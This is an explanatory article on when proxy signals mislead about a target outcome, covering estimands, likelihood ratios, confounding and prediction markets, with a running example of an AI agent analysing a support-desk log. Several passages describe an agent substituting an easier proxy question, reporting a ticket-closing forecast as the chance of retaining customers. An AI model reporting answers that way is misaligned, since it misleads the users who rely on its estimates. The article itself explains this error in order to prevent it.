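# When Proxy Signals Mislead About the Outcome an AI System Is Asked to Estimate

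## What a proxy is and the three kinds of question it may be asked to answer

A proxy is something we can observe that serves as evidence about something we can't observe, or can't observe yet. For example, doctors use blood pressure to judge a patient's risk of a stroke. The stroke is the target, which is the outcome, event or scenario that somebody asked about. AI systems get many questions about targets they have no data on, and they often answer from a proxy. How far to believe such an answer depends on how the proxy and the target are connected and on the kind of question the user asked.

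An invented company sells software by subscription and is thinking of moving customer support from human staff to a chatbot. A manager asks an AI agent whether the move will keep more customers for a year. The target, Y, is whether a customer is still subscribed twelve months later. The agent has no data on Y, but it has the support desk's log, which gives it a proxy, S: whether each ticket (a customer's request for help) closed within a day. T is the way the company runs support, with T = 1 for the chatbot and T = 0 for the staff. U is how hard the customer's problem is, which nobody at the company records.

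Using S can be reasonable, because the company has to decide this quarter and Y will not exist for a year. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, describe a similar difficulty in medicine, where researchers judge a treatment by a "surrogate endpoint", a proxy used when the outcome they care about is too difficult or expensive to measure routinely. Every forecast relies on information already available, so ruling out proxies would rule out forecasting, and the useful question is when to trust a proxy.

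### From a loose request to an estimand

An estimand is the exact quantity to estimate, including which outcome, in whom, under which conditions, and compared with what. Drug companies have had to define it strictly since the clinical-trial guideline ICH E9(R1), and *The Estimand Framework and Causal Inference* (2024) lists the five components that the guideline requires. The manager's question, "Will the chatbot keep more customers?", specifies almost none of them.

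| Component | What the manager has left open |
|---|---|
| Population | All customers, or only those who open a ticket |
| Treatments | The chatbot against today's staff, or against a larger staff at the same cost |
| Endpoint | Still subscribed a year after the switch, or a year after the customer's first ticket |
| Summary measure | The difference between the two shares who stay, or their ratio |
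| Intercurrent events (things that happen along the way and muddy the comparison) | How to count customers who give up on the chatbot and reach a human by phone |

These choices change the number. Suppose one customer in five opens a ticket, and the chatbot retains 4 more out of every 100 customers who do. Among all customers, the gain is 0.8 per 100, assuming the switch doesn't affect customers who never open one. Both figures are correct, and a manager weighing the chatbot's cost could reasonably make a different decision depending on which figure they used.

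The matter cannot be settled from the log, because a dataset does not determine its own estimand (*The Statistical Compass*, 2026). In *What Is Your Estimand?*, Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021) ask researchers to state a theoretical estimand in terms that exist outside any statistical model, then link it to an empirical estimand that data can inform. At the support desk, the theoretical estimand is the chatbot's effect on subscriptions and the empirical estimand is a difference in closing rates. The link between them is the only contentious part. An agent that reports the closing rates as if they settled the manager's question has committed question substitution, which means answering a question that is easier to measure in place of the one asked.

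### Prediction and intervention

The most important choice in defining a target is whether the quantity is associational or causal. *Reorganizing Graduate Statistical Inference for Modern Biostatistical Practice* (2026) includes this among the things a target must make explicit.

Prediction is associational: it estimates how likely the target is given the observed proxy, written P(Y | S). Suppose the manager only wants to know which customers are about to leave, so that someone can phone them. A ticket that stayed open for a week may be a good warning sign even if slow service never drove anyone away, because a hard problem could cause both the delay and the departure. Prediction needs only a stable association, one that holds for the next customers as it did for the earlier ones. Likelihood ratios determine how far a single closed ticket should move the estimate. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2019)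 write in *A Second Chance to Get Causal Inference Right* that a prediction task can run almost automatically once there is a large dataset with inputs and outputs, an algorithm that maps one to the other, and a metric for scoring the result. The company's log has inputs but no outputs, so the agent cannot estimate even P(Y | S) until somebody joins the log to the subscription records or takes the association from another source.

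An intervention question is about what happens if somebody acts, and is written P(Y | do(T)). The "do" means that someone sets T from outside rather than observing its value. Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, gives the example of a shop that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. The shop cannot work this out from sales data alone, because customers may react quite differently from the way they did when prices rose in the past, under other market conditions.

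Ordinary wording hides the difference between asking how likely an outcome is and asking what effect an action has on it. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, consider a trial that randomly assigns patients to a drug or a placebo, where some patients do not take what they were given. One could ask how likely recovery is for a patient who in fact took the drug, or what effect taking the drug has on recovery. One can estimate the likelihood directly from the trial's records, but not the effect in the same way, because patients decided for themselves whether to comply, and their health may have influenced both that decision and their recovery. Similarly, a support desk could ask whether customers who use the chatbot stay longer, or whether customers would stay longer if the desk moved them to the chatbot. If people with easy questions tend to choose the chatbot,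 the answer to the first question could be yes and the answer to the second no.

A variable can therefore predict an outcome well even when changing that variable would not improve the outcome. Hernán and colleagues point out that a previous stay in hospital may help to predict which heart patients will die, but nobody would propose to prevent deaths by refusing to admit patients. They also note that an analyst can check a prediction against later outcomes, whereas no algorithm can measure the accuracy of a causal conclusion from observational data alone. The exceptions are systems with known rules. A program that has learned Go can predict what would follow from a move it did not make, because the rules determine the consequences, but nobody knows equivalent rules for how a company's customers behave.

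Potential outcomes are another way to write the intervention question. For a given customer, Y(1) is whether she would still be subscribed after a year with the chatbot, and Y(0) is whether she would still be subscribed after a year with the staff. Nobody ever sees both for the same customer, but one can hope to learn the average causal effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], which is the mean difference across the population.

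An experiment is the most direct way to justify a claim about an effect. If a coin flip decides who gets the chatbot, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including the unrecorded U, so the difference in how many stay estimates the effect. Web companies routinely do this and call it A/B testing. But an A/B test that stops after a week has measured S, so it establishes only the chatbot's effect on closing times. Randomisation does not justify the further inference from closing times to subscriptions.

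### Diagrams and identifiability

Without an experiment on the target itself, the licence has to come from causal assumptions, and a causal diagram is a compact way to write them down. An arrow from one variable to another means that the one affects the other by a route that bypasses everything else in the diagram. Three patterns matter for proxies:

- A fork, S ← U → Y. Hard problems take longer to close, and they also make customers leave.
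- A chain, T → S → Y. The chatbot closes tickets sooner, and quick closing keeps customers.
- A direct path, T → Y. The chatbot pleases or annoys customers in ways that closing times do not reflect.

All three may be present at one support desk. Leaving an arrow out of the diagram is a stronger assumption than including one. For example, omitting the arrow from T (the chatbot) to Y (loyalty) assumes that the chatbot affects loyalty only through the other variables shown. To represent do(T), the analyst removes the arrows into T, fixes its value and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged.

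A quantity is identifiable if one can compute it from the available kind of data under stated causal assumptions. In Pearl and Bareinboim's formal definition, any two models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same distribution of data must also imply the same value for the quantity. For example, customers might stay with one company because their tickets close quickly, while at another only the difficulty of the problem matters. Both companies could produce the same table of closing times and subscriptions, but speeding up the desk would help only the first. A table of S and Y, however long, is therefore not enough to determine the effect of speeding up the desk. If the company also recorded U, and U were the only common cause of S and Y, the effect would be identifiable: P(Y | do(S)) = Σ P(Y | S, u) P(u), summed over the levels of difficulty u.

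Collecting more data from a biased proxy does not correct its bias. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who score a language model with an automated judge that favours long answers, and who have no unbiased human ratings to compare with its scores. Judging more answers gives them a more precise estimate of the model's average score from that judge, which is still the wrong quantity.

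Pearl argues that when a question is not identifiable, the procedure should stop and report failure. An AI agent should therefore abstain by telling the user that the question cannot be answered from the data. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) is a benchmark for data-science agents that includes questions with no identifiable answer, on which an agent earns credit only by abstaining. On 100 tasks, each run three times, GPT-6 Astra was right on 96.1% of those scored simply as right or wrong, compared with 81.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 66.5% for Qwen 3.6 35B. These figures combine abstentions with other answers, so they are at best a rough guide to how often a model abstains when it should. The tasks also come with a story from which the agent can work out the diagram, which is more information than the manager supplied.

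### Screening off

Suppose the company has a sound experiment on S and wants to draw a conclusion about Y. Ideally, the proxy would capture everything about the chatbot that bears on whether customers stay. Hans Reichenbach named this idea "screening off", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) defines it. At the support desk, S screens T off from Y if P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S). This means that once we know whether the ticket closed within a day, knowing who handled it doesn't improve our prediction of whether the customer will stay.

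An example with invented numbers shows how much the retention estimate depends on screening off. The staff close 60% of tickets within a day. Of those customers, 90% stay for the year, and of the rest, 70% stay, so overall retention is 82%. The chatbot closes 80% of tickets within a day. If screening off holds, the same 90% and 70% apply, and retention rises to 86%. But if only 85% of the customers whose tickets the chatbot closes quickly stay, and the 70% is unchanged, retention remains at 82% despite the higher closing rate. If fewer than 85% stay, retention falls even though the proxy has improved, a pattern known as the surrogate paradox.

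Screening off fails most obviously if T has a direct path to Y, as when the chatbot closes the ticket but leaves the customer annoyed. It can also fail without a direct path if a common cause U affects both S and Y. Suppose U is the difficulty of the customer's problem, and the chatbot quickly closes hard tickets that the staff would have left overnight. Its quickly closed tickets then include more hard problems than the staff's did, and customers with hard problems are more likely to leave whatever the desk does. Among quickly closed tickets, knowing that the chatbot handled one therefore still helps predict whether the customer will leave, even though the chatbot affects Y only through S.

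### Transport

A transport question is whether a predictive or causal answer still holds in another place, time or population. A regime is the set of conditions under which someone learned the link between proxy and target, including the population, policy, incentives and technology. Statisticians use the word broadly. In *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013), regimes may differ in location or period, or in whether someone only observes a system or intervenes in it. On that view, moving from observing to intervening is also a kind of transport. According to *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020), for such a transfer to be legitimate, some part of the relationship, such as the distribution of the outcome given the treatment, has to stay the same across the regimes.

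Suppose the company ran the full year-long experiment in Spain. With the chatbot, it lost 6 more of every hundred new customers and kept 2 more of every hundred established ones. Half the Spanish customers are new, so the overall effect was a loss of 2 in a hundred. In Germany only one customer in ten is new. If new and established customers react there as they did in Spain, the German effect is a gain of 1.2 in a hundred. The analyst treats the effect within each group as stable and reweights it by the new country's customer mix: P′(Y | do(T)) = Σ P(Y | do(T), z) P′(z), where z is the customer group and the prime marks the new population.

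Pearl and Bareinboim derive this formula for applying the results of a trial in Los Angeles to New York, where people are older. The formula can fail when they replace age with a proxy for it, language skill. The cities' language scores may differ because their ages differ, in which case reweighting may be needed. Or the ages may be the same and New Yorkers may learn the language younger, in which case the Los Angeles result applies unchanged. If nobody recorded age, the data look the same in both cases. Choosing between them requires knowing why the populations differ, which can't be learned by comparing their statistics.

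A mercury barometer is a proxy that does well on one of the three questions and badly on the other two. A fall in air pressure both lowers the column and brings on a storm, so the pattern is a fork, and the reading is an excellent basis for prediction. But changing the reading does not change the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who sets the dial with a randomising device, which removes its correlation with storms. If the experimenter checks the air pressure before choosing where to set the dial, the correlation can survive, though the dial still has no effect on the weather. Similarly, a company that tries its chatbot first in the branches with the most contented customers has intervened, but has not set T independently of the things that affect Y. The barometer also transports badly, because it reads low in a mountain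 town even in fine weather, and a rule learned at sea level would forecast a storm there every day. Correcting for the altitude makes the forecasts good again.

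## How far a proxy event should move the estimate of a target scenario

A falling barometer is good evidence of a storm because barometers fall before most storms and before few fine days. If they fell just as often before fine days, a fall would not be evidence of a storm, however reliably barometers fell before storms. The likelihood ratio measures this difference as the probability of the proxy event if the target scenario is true, divided by its probability if the scenario is false.

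### Updating by likelihood ratio

Suppose the manager's prior, the estimate before any new evidence, is a 30% chance that the chatbot will keep more customers than the staff would. The company tries the chatbot for a month, and the share of tickets closed within a day goes up. The manager judges that the probability of this rise is 0.8 if the chatbot will keep more customers and 0.4 if it won't. The second number is as high as 0.4 because a chatbot can close tickets quickly without making anyone want to stay. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2.

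Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. Odds of 30 to 70 become 60 to 70, which is a probability of 60/130, or about 46%. The same sum in probabilities is:

P(target | event) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 0.46

A manager who ends up 80% confident in the chatbot has confused the probability of the event given the target with the probability of the target given the event. The estimate also depends on how likely the rise would be with a chatbot that loses customers. If that probability were also 80%, the estimate should stay at 30%.

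If the closing rate does not rise, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.6, or one third, and the estimate falls to 12.5%. The rate has a 52% chance of rising, and the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average to the original 30%. This holds for any proxy, so anyone who expects the evidence to raise their estimate on average should have raised it already.

The same ratio moves different priors by different amounts. In the earlier example, 82% of the staff's customers stay for the year. A ticket closed within a day is about twice as common among those who stay (66%) as among those who leave (33%). Learning that one customer's ticket closed within a day therefore raises the estimate for her from 82% to 90%.

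We can multiply the likelihood ratios of several proxies only if the proxies are independent of each other once we know whether the target is true. Suppose the average reply time also improves during the trial month, with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the two measures are independent in this sense, the manager's estimate rises from 46% to 63%. But if tickets close sooner only because replies come sooner, the second measure repeats the first and the estimate should stay near 46%.

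### Reporting the event as if it were the scenario

The 52% chance that the closing rate rises at all in the trial month is also easy to misuse. An agent that forecasts the closing rate and reports 52% to the manager as the chance of keeping more customers has answered a different question, and in this case overstated the chance by 22 points. The forecast of the closing rate may be excellent, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

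This error is easy to make with forecasting questions because they need resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the answer was yes or no. The scenarios people care about are usually too vague for such rules to settle. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes an expert, interviewed for a study of AI risk, who wanted to know whether anyone would develop an "advanced, planning, strategically-aware" AI, as defined by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. The resolvable version asked whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident that such a system existed. The system could exist while Carlsmith was only 80% sure, or he could be sure and wrong. The question writers used a template that made them consider such false negatives and false positives, but they could only choose which mismatch between the question and the scenario to accept.

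Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, reports that a colleague knew of at least five ways to turn "human-level AGI" into a resolvable question. Questions about automation have a similar problem. Portable music players offered a different way to hear music without automating concert halls, so a question about the share of concert work done by machines would have missed the change. Sempere's partial remedy is to ask several overlapping questions and combine them into an index. This takes more effort, and some ideas, such as "disempowering humanity", stay ambiguous even then.

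Small differences in wording can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2047 when asked about all "tasks" and by 2116 when asked about all "occupations". The survey did not establish whether respondents saw these as two different events or were reacting to the phrasing and the surrounding questions. Anyone who uses one of those dates as a forecast of "human-level AI" has to decide which event that phrase means.

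### Measuring how informative a question is

A large likelihood ratio does not make a question worth asking if the event almost never happens. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts, has tried to measure this. In *Conditional Trees*, the value of information of a question is the amount by which its answer will change somebody's belief about the target, averaged over the possible answers. With U for the target and c for a yes to the proxy question, the definition is:

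VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U | c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U | not c) ‖ P(U))

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. When an estimate moves from p to q, the divergence equals q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

For the trial month, a rise in the closing rate raises the manager's estimate from 30% to 46%, a divergence of 0.083 bits. No rise lowers it to 12.5%, a divergence of 0.124 bits. Weighting these divergences by the probabilities of the two outcomes, 0.52 and 0.48, gives a value of information of 0.103 bits. The most she could gain from any question is 0.881 bits, the entropy of a 30% belief, which she would gain by learning the target itself. The closing rate therefore provides about 12% of the maximum.

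Now suppose the company instead asks whether the closing rate will rise by at least 20 points, which the manager thinks is much less likely either way.

| Proxy event | Probability if target true | Probability if target false | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't | Share of maximum information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing rate rises | 0.8 | 0.4 | 46% | 12.5% | 12% |
| Closing rate rises by 20 points | 0.3 | 0.05 | 72% | 24% | 9% |

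The stricter event has a likelihood ratio of 6 rather than 2, but asking whether it happened is less informative, because seven times in eight the answer will be no and the estimate will barely change.

McCaslin and colleagues used this measure to look for early signs of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on short-term questions. Each interviewee described events that would raise or lower their estimate, and the team turned these into 75 resolvable questions. Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute judging each of the 75 questions, and about twenty minutes on each question in a smaller set. For comparison, they rated ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms.

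Nine of the 13 interview questions that went through the longer rating scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The best question overall was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and draw an ineffective response. It scored 6.34% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question, which was whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning a superintelligence. Even the best question left these forecasters with more than nine tenths of their uncertainty.

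These scores describe what the forecasters believe, and nobody yet knows whether those beliefs are right. With eight raters, one person can determine a ranking, and according to the study, a single strong opinion lifted its top question for 2030. Scores also depend on who does the rating. A question on whether there would still be no aligned AGI in 2070 scored 14.71% among a group of concerned experts and 0.37% among the superforecasters. Many forecasters also first gave inconsistent probabilities. For example, a 20% chance of a warning event and a 10% chance of extinction given that event imply at least a 2% chance of extinction, which contradicts an overall estimate of 1%. The survey software checked for such inconsistencies and asked people to revise.

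McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their trees to be causal, so the scores measure only prediction. The same caution applies to conditional prediction markets, where people bet on what will follow if some event happens.

### Why one question rarely settles a large disagreement

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes a search for near-term events that could narrow disagreement about a distant target. For eight weeks in 2023, 22 people discussed the risk of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. Half were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and half were experts who were worried about AI. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants did not attribute their changes to the discussions.

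The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and shift their views the most. One strong candidate was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find dangerous capabilities such as replicating autonomously and avoiding shutdown. The institute scored questions by how much it expected the answer to reduce the disagreement. For a median pair of participants, it expected one of the best questions to narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points by about 1.2 points, or roughly 5%.

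The arithmetic of updating makes a much larger figure unlikely, even after eight weeks of work. A sceptic at 0.12% who would move to 20% after some event can give that event a probability of at most 0.6%, since otherwise her present estimate would be higher. The worried expert may think the same event quite likely, in which case its absence should lower his estimate. Even so, the institute points out that if one question could be expected to remove most of a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. It leaves open whether better questions exist, and whether several events together would remove more of the disagreement, because the participants did not estimate how the events were correlated.

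### Short-term proxies for long-term forecasts

Forecasters improve, and researchers learn whom to trust, by comparing forecasts with what happened. For a question about 2100, that comparison comes too late to be useful. In *Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts*, a talk at the Global Priorities Institute, Tereick proposes asking about an earlier event S that bears on the long-term event L. Once S resolves, organisers can pay people for accuracy, give them feedback and identify the good forecasters. In the talk's example, L is an AI with superhuman abilities across a broad range of cognitive tasks, and S is an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025, which resolved S while L was still open.

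Tereick judges a proxy by its sensitivity, the chance that S happens if L will, and its specificity, the chance that S doesn't happen if L won't. The likelihood ratio of a yes is the sensitivity divided by one minus the specificity, so for the manager's trial month, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.6, it is again 2. A question can easily be perfect on one of the two measures and still be useless. For example, asking whether AI will have those superhuman abilities within a few years has perfect specificity if abilities once gained are not lost. But the answer may well be no in almost every future, including those in which L comes true later.

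Under the proposal, experts in the subject write the questions and skilled forecasters supply the probabilities. An expert can think of possibilities that an outsider would miss, such as an obscure technical milestone, but may be no better than the outsider at judging how likely they are. The forecasters estimate P(S), P(L | S) and P(L | not S). These determine the joint distribution of S and L, so organisers can calculate the question's value of information and pay its author immediately.

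P(L | S) is still a forecast about L, so nobody can score it in time and forecasters have little reason to work on it. Tereick suggests a "truth serum", a payment rule that compares people's answers with each other. For each forecaster, the organisers draw two others at random and check whose estimate of P(S) is closer to that forecaster's. If the same person's estimate of P(L | S) is not also the closer one, the forecaster pays a penalty. This rewards honesty only if forecasters' private knowledge comes mainly from deep facts that affect both S and L, such as physical limits on computing. If they mostly know about passing matters, such as office politics at one company in the year S resolves, agreement on S is weak evidence of agreement on L and the incentive fails. Tereick presents the scheme as a set of ideas and had not yet worked out the theory of how best to score questions.

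Sempere warns that skill at short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones, a problem that better payments would not solve. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule over six months but possibly a bad one over thirty years. Suppose a great pandemic has a 2% chance of occurring each year. Until one comes, which takes fifty years on average, people who always forecast 0% will have a better record than people who forecast 2%. Anyone who judged forecasters by these short-term proxies would meanwhile trust the wrong group.

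### The dispute over the LEAP survey

Another way to make a vague question scorable is to let a future panel decide the answer. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which included scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the report, the average expert gave a 23% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks.

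*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) points out that the survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching" the general level of progress. Two steps separate that percentage from the chance that the scenario happens.

One is the word "matching", because some scenario has to be the closest of the three even if the world resembles none of them. A complete halt in AI progress would count as "slow", and a world that fell well short of the rapid description could still count as "rapid". A scenario can therefore be much more likely to be the best match than to come true as described. One of the report's authors quickly accepted this point and agreed to restore the qualifier.

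The other step converts a share of votes into a probability. Bouchard compared it to an election forecast, where a candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote may have a far better than 55% chance of winning. The blogger titotal worked through a related example in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025). In it, an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and that the panel would have a 90% chance of picking "rapid" if progress were rapid and a 20% chance if it weren't. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

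The same arithmetic applies to vote shares if the 90% and 20% are the shares of panelists who would choose "rapid" in each case. An expert who expected an average vote share of 23% would then believe that rapid progress was only about 4% likely. These inputs are invented, and others would give a different answer, but the survey did not collect the information needed to choose between them. It is also unclear which question people answered. At least one respondent said he had misread it, and others may well have done the same, since the scenario descriptions ran to several pages.

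By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. It defended asking about a panel vote, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a direct question could not be scored, while a vote can. Ezra Karger of the institute added that asking about the panel separates a stubborn expert's own opinion from what their peers will conclude, and that the report's main findings rested on several other pieces of evidence. titotal granted that scorable questions are useful but wanted the direct question asked as well. That seems right, because only both answers together would show how far an expert's forecast of the panel differs from their forecast of AI.

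### How AI forecasters use indirect evidence

AI forecasting agents that search the web face the manager's problem repeatedly, since most of what they find bears on the question only indirectly. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Kevin Murphy (2026) found that estimating likelihoods and applying Bayes' rule explicitly was less accurate than letting the language model revise its probability by judgement while keeping a written summary of the evidence. Applying Bayes' rule correctly doesn't help a model whose likelihoods, say 0.8 and 0.4, are bad guesses.

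*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) paired questions from the forecasting site Metaculus with news items (1,613 pairs) and compared each model's forecast revisions with the human crowd's. The models revised their forecasts too little, and the best of them matched the crowd's direction (up, down or unchanged) in only 35% of cases. The best figure rose to 49% when the researchers asked for the direction alone. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, so these results are a poor guide to today's strongest systems.

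Larger models can also update in the wrong direction. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues, 2026) studied 111 prediction markets about Ukraine, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. When the question was whether one side would capture a town, English-language news often moved the models' forecasts towards capture. Those shifts were wrong 64–72% of the time, judged against the later market price. A model that had already seen the outcomes in training made the mistake about as often, which suggests that the news caused it. A likely explanation is that reports of an advance appear whether or not the town later falls, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1, but the models treat it as higher. Adding Ukrainian military sources reduced the bias but did not reliably make the forecasts more accurate.

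When a market covers exactly the user's question, copying its price is often sensible, but the price in a related market gives only the probability of a proxy event. Most tests cover the first case, which is easier. When *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) included market data in the prompt, most models' forecasts stayed close to the market's, though Llama 4 Scout gave too little weight to outcomes that traders considered nearly certain.

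A forecast can stay close to the market price and still be less accurate. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, compare systems by Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. The best language model in an earlier benchmark was given the market price and scored 0.109, but would have scored 0.096 by repeating it. Their own system, also given the price, scored 0.075. They warn that access to prices can hide differences in skill that matter on questions with no market.

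Murphy's results show that the market price is a strong baseline. Of four agents tested on 400 cases, only his did significantly better overall than a rule that used the market price where there was one and a historical base rate elsewhere. Its significant gains came on the questions without a market, and none of the four significantly beat the price on market questions. Instructions may help a model use a price well. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), which studied bets on the words executives would use in earnings calls, got better-calibrated forecasts when the model treated the market's probability as a baseline to evaluate.

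*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) tests what agents can do without the shortcut. It recorded search results for 150 open market questions in September 2026, removed every item that showed the question's own price, and merged near-duplicate articles so that repeated coverage would not count as additional evidence. It later replayed the results to several models, all of which forecast less accurately than the market. Where models trailed furthest, public information that the search had missed accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading did. Switching to a different search service changed a model's score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models.

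## Confounding: when the proxy and the outcome share a cause

An agent that found all the public information and weighed it correctly would still have only a forecast, and a good forecast can be a bad guide to action if the proxy and the target share a cause. Statisticians call such a cause a confounder. It makes two things vary together even if neither affects the other. At the support desk, the obvious candidate is U, the difficulty of the customer's problem.

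### Easy and hard tickets

Suppose that half of the customers who open a ticket have an easy problem and half have a hard one. The staff close 90% of the easy tickets within a day and 30% of the hard ones. Of the customers with easy problems, 90% stay for the year, compared with 60% of those with hard problems. Within each group, closing the ticket has no effect on whether the customer stays. For 200 customers, the expected numbers are:

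| | Closed within a day | Of these, stay | Not closed | Of these, stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with easy problems | 90 | 81 | 10 | 9 |
| 100 with hard problems | 30 | 18 | 70 | 42 |
| All 200 | 120 | 99 (82.5%) | 80 | 51 (63.75%) |

Of the customers whose tickets are closed within a day, 82.5% stay, compared with about 64% of the others. The gap helps in deciding whom to phone, since a customer whose ticket is still open after a day is about twice as likely to leave.

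The gap does not measure the effect of closing more tickets. If the company hired enough staff to close every ticket within a day, an agent that mistook the gap for that effect would forecast a rise in retention from 75% to 82.5%. But retention would stay at 75%, because half the customers would still have hard problems. A closed ticket would no longer predict higher retention, because it would no longer suggest that the problem was easy. If hurrying the hard tickets annoyed customers even slightly, retention would fall as the closing rate rose, which is one way the surrogate paradox can arise.

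### Adjusting for the common cause

If the company recorded difficulty, the agent could get the right answer from the same log. Observing a closed ticket and closing one from outside lead to different sums:

P(Y | S = 1) = 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.825

P(Y | do(S = 1)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.75

Both lines average the same two retention rates, 90% and 60%. The first weights them by the mix of problems among closed tickets, three quarters of which are easy. The second uses the mix among all customers, because closing every ticket would not change what people need help with. For tickets left open, the first method gives 0.6375. The second gives 0.75 again, so its estimated effect of closing a ticket is zero.

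The second line uses backdoor adjustment. A backdoor path is a route between S and Y in the diagram that begins with an arrow into S, as S ← U → Y does. Under the backdoor criterion, it is enough to adjust for a set of variables that blocks every such path and includes nothing that S affects. The log must also contain both closed and open tickets at each level of difficulty. If the staff closed every easy ticket, the log would not show what happens to customers whose easy tickets stay open.

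Nobody at the invented company records U, so the agent can't compute this sum. Without U, the log would look the same if quick closing itself raised retention from 64% to 82.5%.

Adjusting for an imperfect measure of U removes only part of the false effect. Suppose staff tag each ticket as easy or hard, and the tags are right 80% of the time, with random errors. Adjusting for the tag reduces the false effect from 18.75 points to 14.3. If the tags are right 95% of the time, 5.7 points remain.

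### Adjusting for the wrong variable

Adjusting for everything in the log, as an agent might do in response, can create a bias where there was none. Suppose the company flips a coin to decide which tickets to close within a day, so closing shares no cause with anything else. Half the customers are content and 90% of them stay, while the other half are discontented and 60% of them stay. As before, closing a ticket has no effect on staying. A plain comparison of tickets closed within a day with the rest gives the correct answer, since 75% of customers stay in both groups.

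Now suppose that customers complain if their ticket stays open or if they were already discontented, and that the agent looks only at those who complained. The complainers with closed tickets are all discontented, so 60% of them stay. Those with open tickets include both contented and discontented customers, so 75% of them stay. Among complainers, closing a ticket therefore appears to lower retention by 15 percentage points. A complaint is a collider, a variable that two others both affect, and selecting on a collider makes its causes correlated even if they are otherwise unrelated.

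Another mistake is adjusting for a step through which the proxy affects the outcome. If quick closing keeps customers by making them satisfied, comparing only equally satisfied customers hides that effect. To choose what to adjust for, the analyst has to know which variables cause which, and the log does not record this.

### Conditional prediction markets

A company could also get forecasts from a conditional prediction market, where people bet on an outcome and get their money back unless some condition holds. The manager could open one market on retention if the company adopts the chatbot and another on retention if it keeps the staff. Even if the prices are perfect forecasts, they estimate the conditional probabilities P(Y | T = 1) and P(Y | T = 0), which need not equal the probabilities that would result from making each choice.

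In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed using such prices to inform decisions. Applied to government, the idea became known as futarchy, in which voters decide what outcomes they want and markets choose the policies most likely to bring them about. In an early objection, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, Anders_H (2015) gave an example of a futarchy choosing wrongly because its markets estimate non-causal probabilities.

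The blogger Dynomight illustrates this in *Prediction market does not imply causation* with a real market from 2022. Its prices implied an 18% chance that somebody would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and a 5.4% chance if it did not. Dynomight thinks the gap is probably causal, with a no-fly zone leading to clashes and then escalation. But the prices would also make sense if the declaration itself were harmless. Outsiders don't know how aggressive NATO's leaders are. A declaration would suggest that they are very aggressive, and aggressive leaders might also raise the risk of nuclear war in other ways, such as by sending tanks.

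In an invented example, traders think the company is equally likely to be healthy or short of cash, and only its board knows which. A company short of cash has an 80% chance of switching to the chatbot, and a healthy one has a 20% chance. With staff, a healthy company keeps 80% of its customers and one short of cash keeps 60%. The chatbot adds 2 points in both cases. The right price is then 66% for the chatbot market and 76% for the staff market. These prices could mislead the manager into thinking the chatbot lowers retention by 10 points when it would raise it by 2, even though every trader has reasoned correctly.

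Requiring the decision to come well before the outcome removes reverse causation, as when a falling share price causes a board to dismiss its chief executive, but it doesn't remove common causes. Running separate markets for a healthy company and one short of cash would be a form of backdoor adjustment, with the same difficulty in choosing the right variables. Dynomight describes this option but advises against it.

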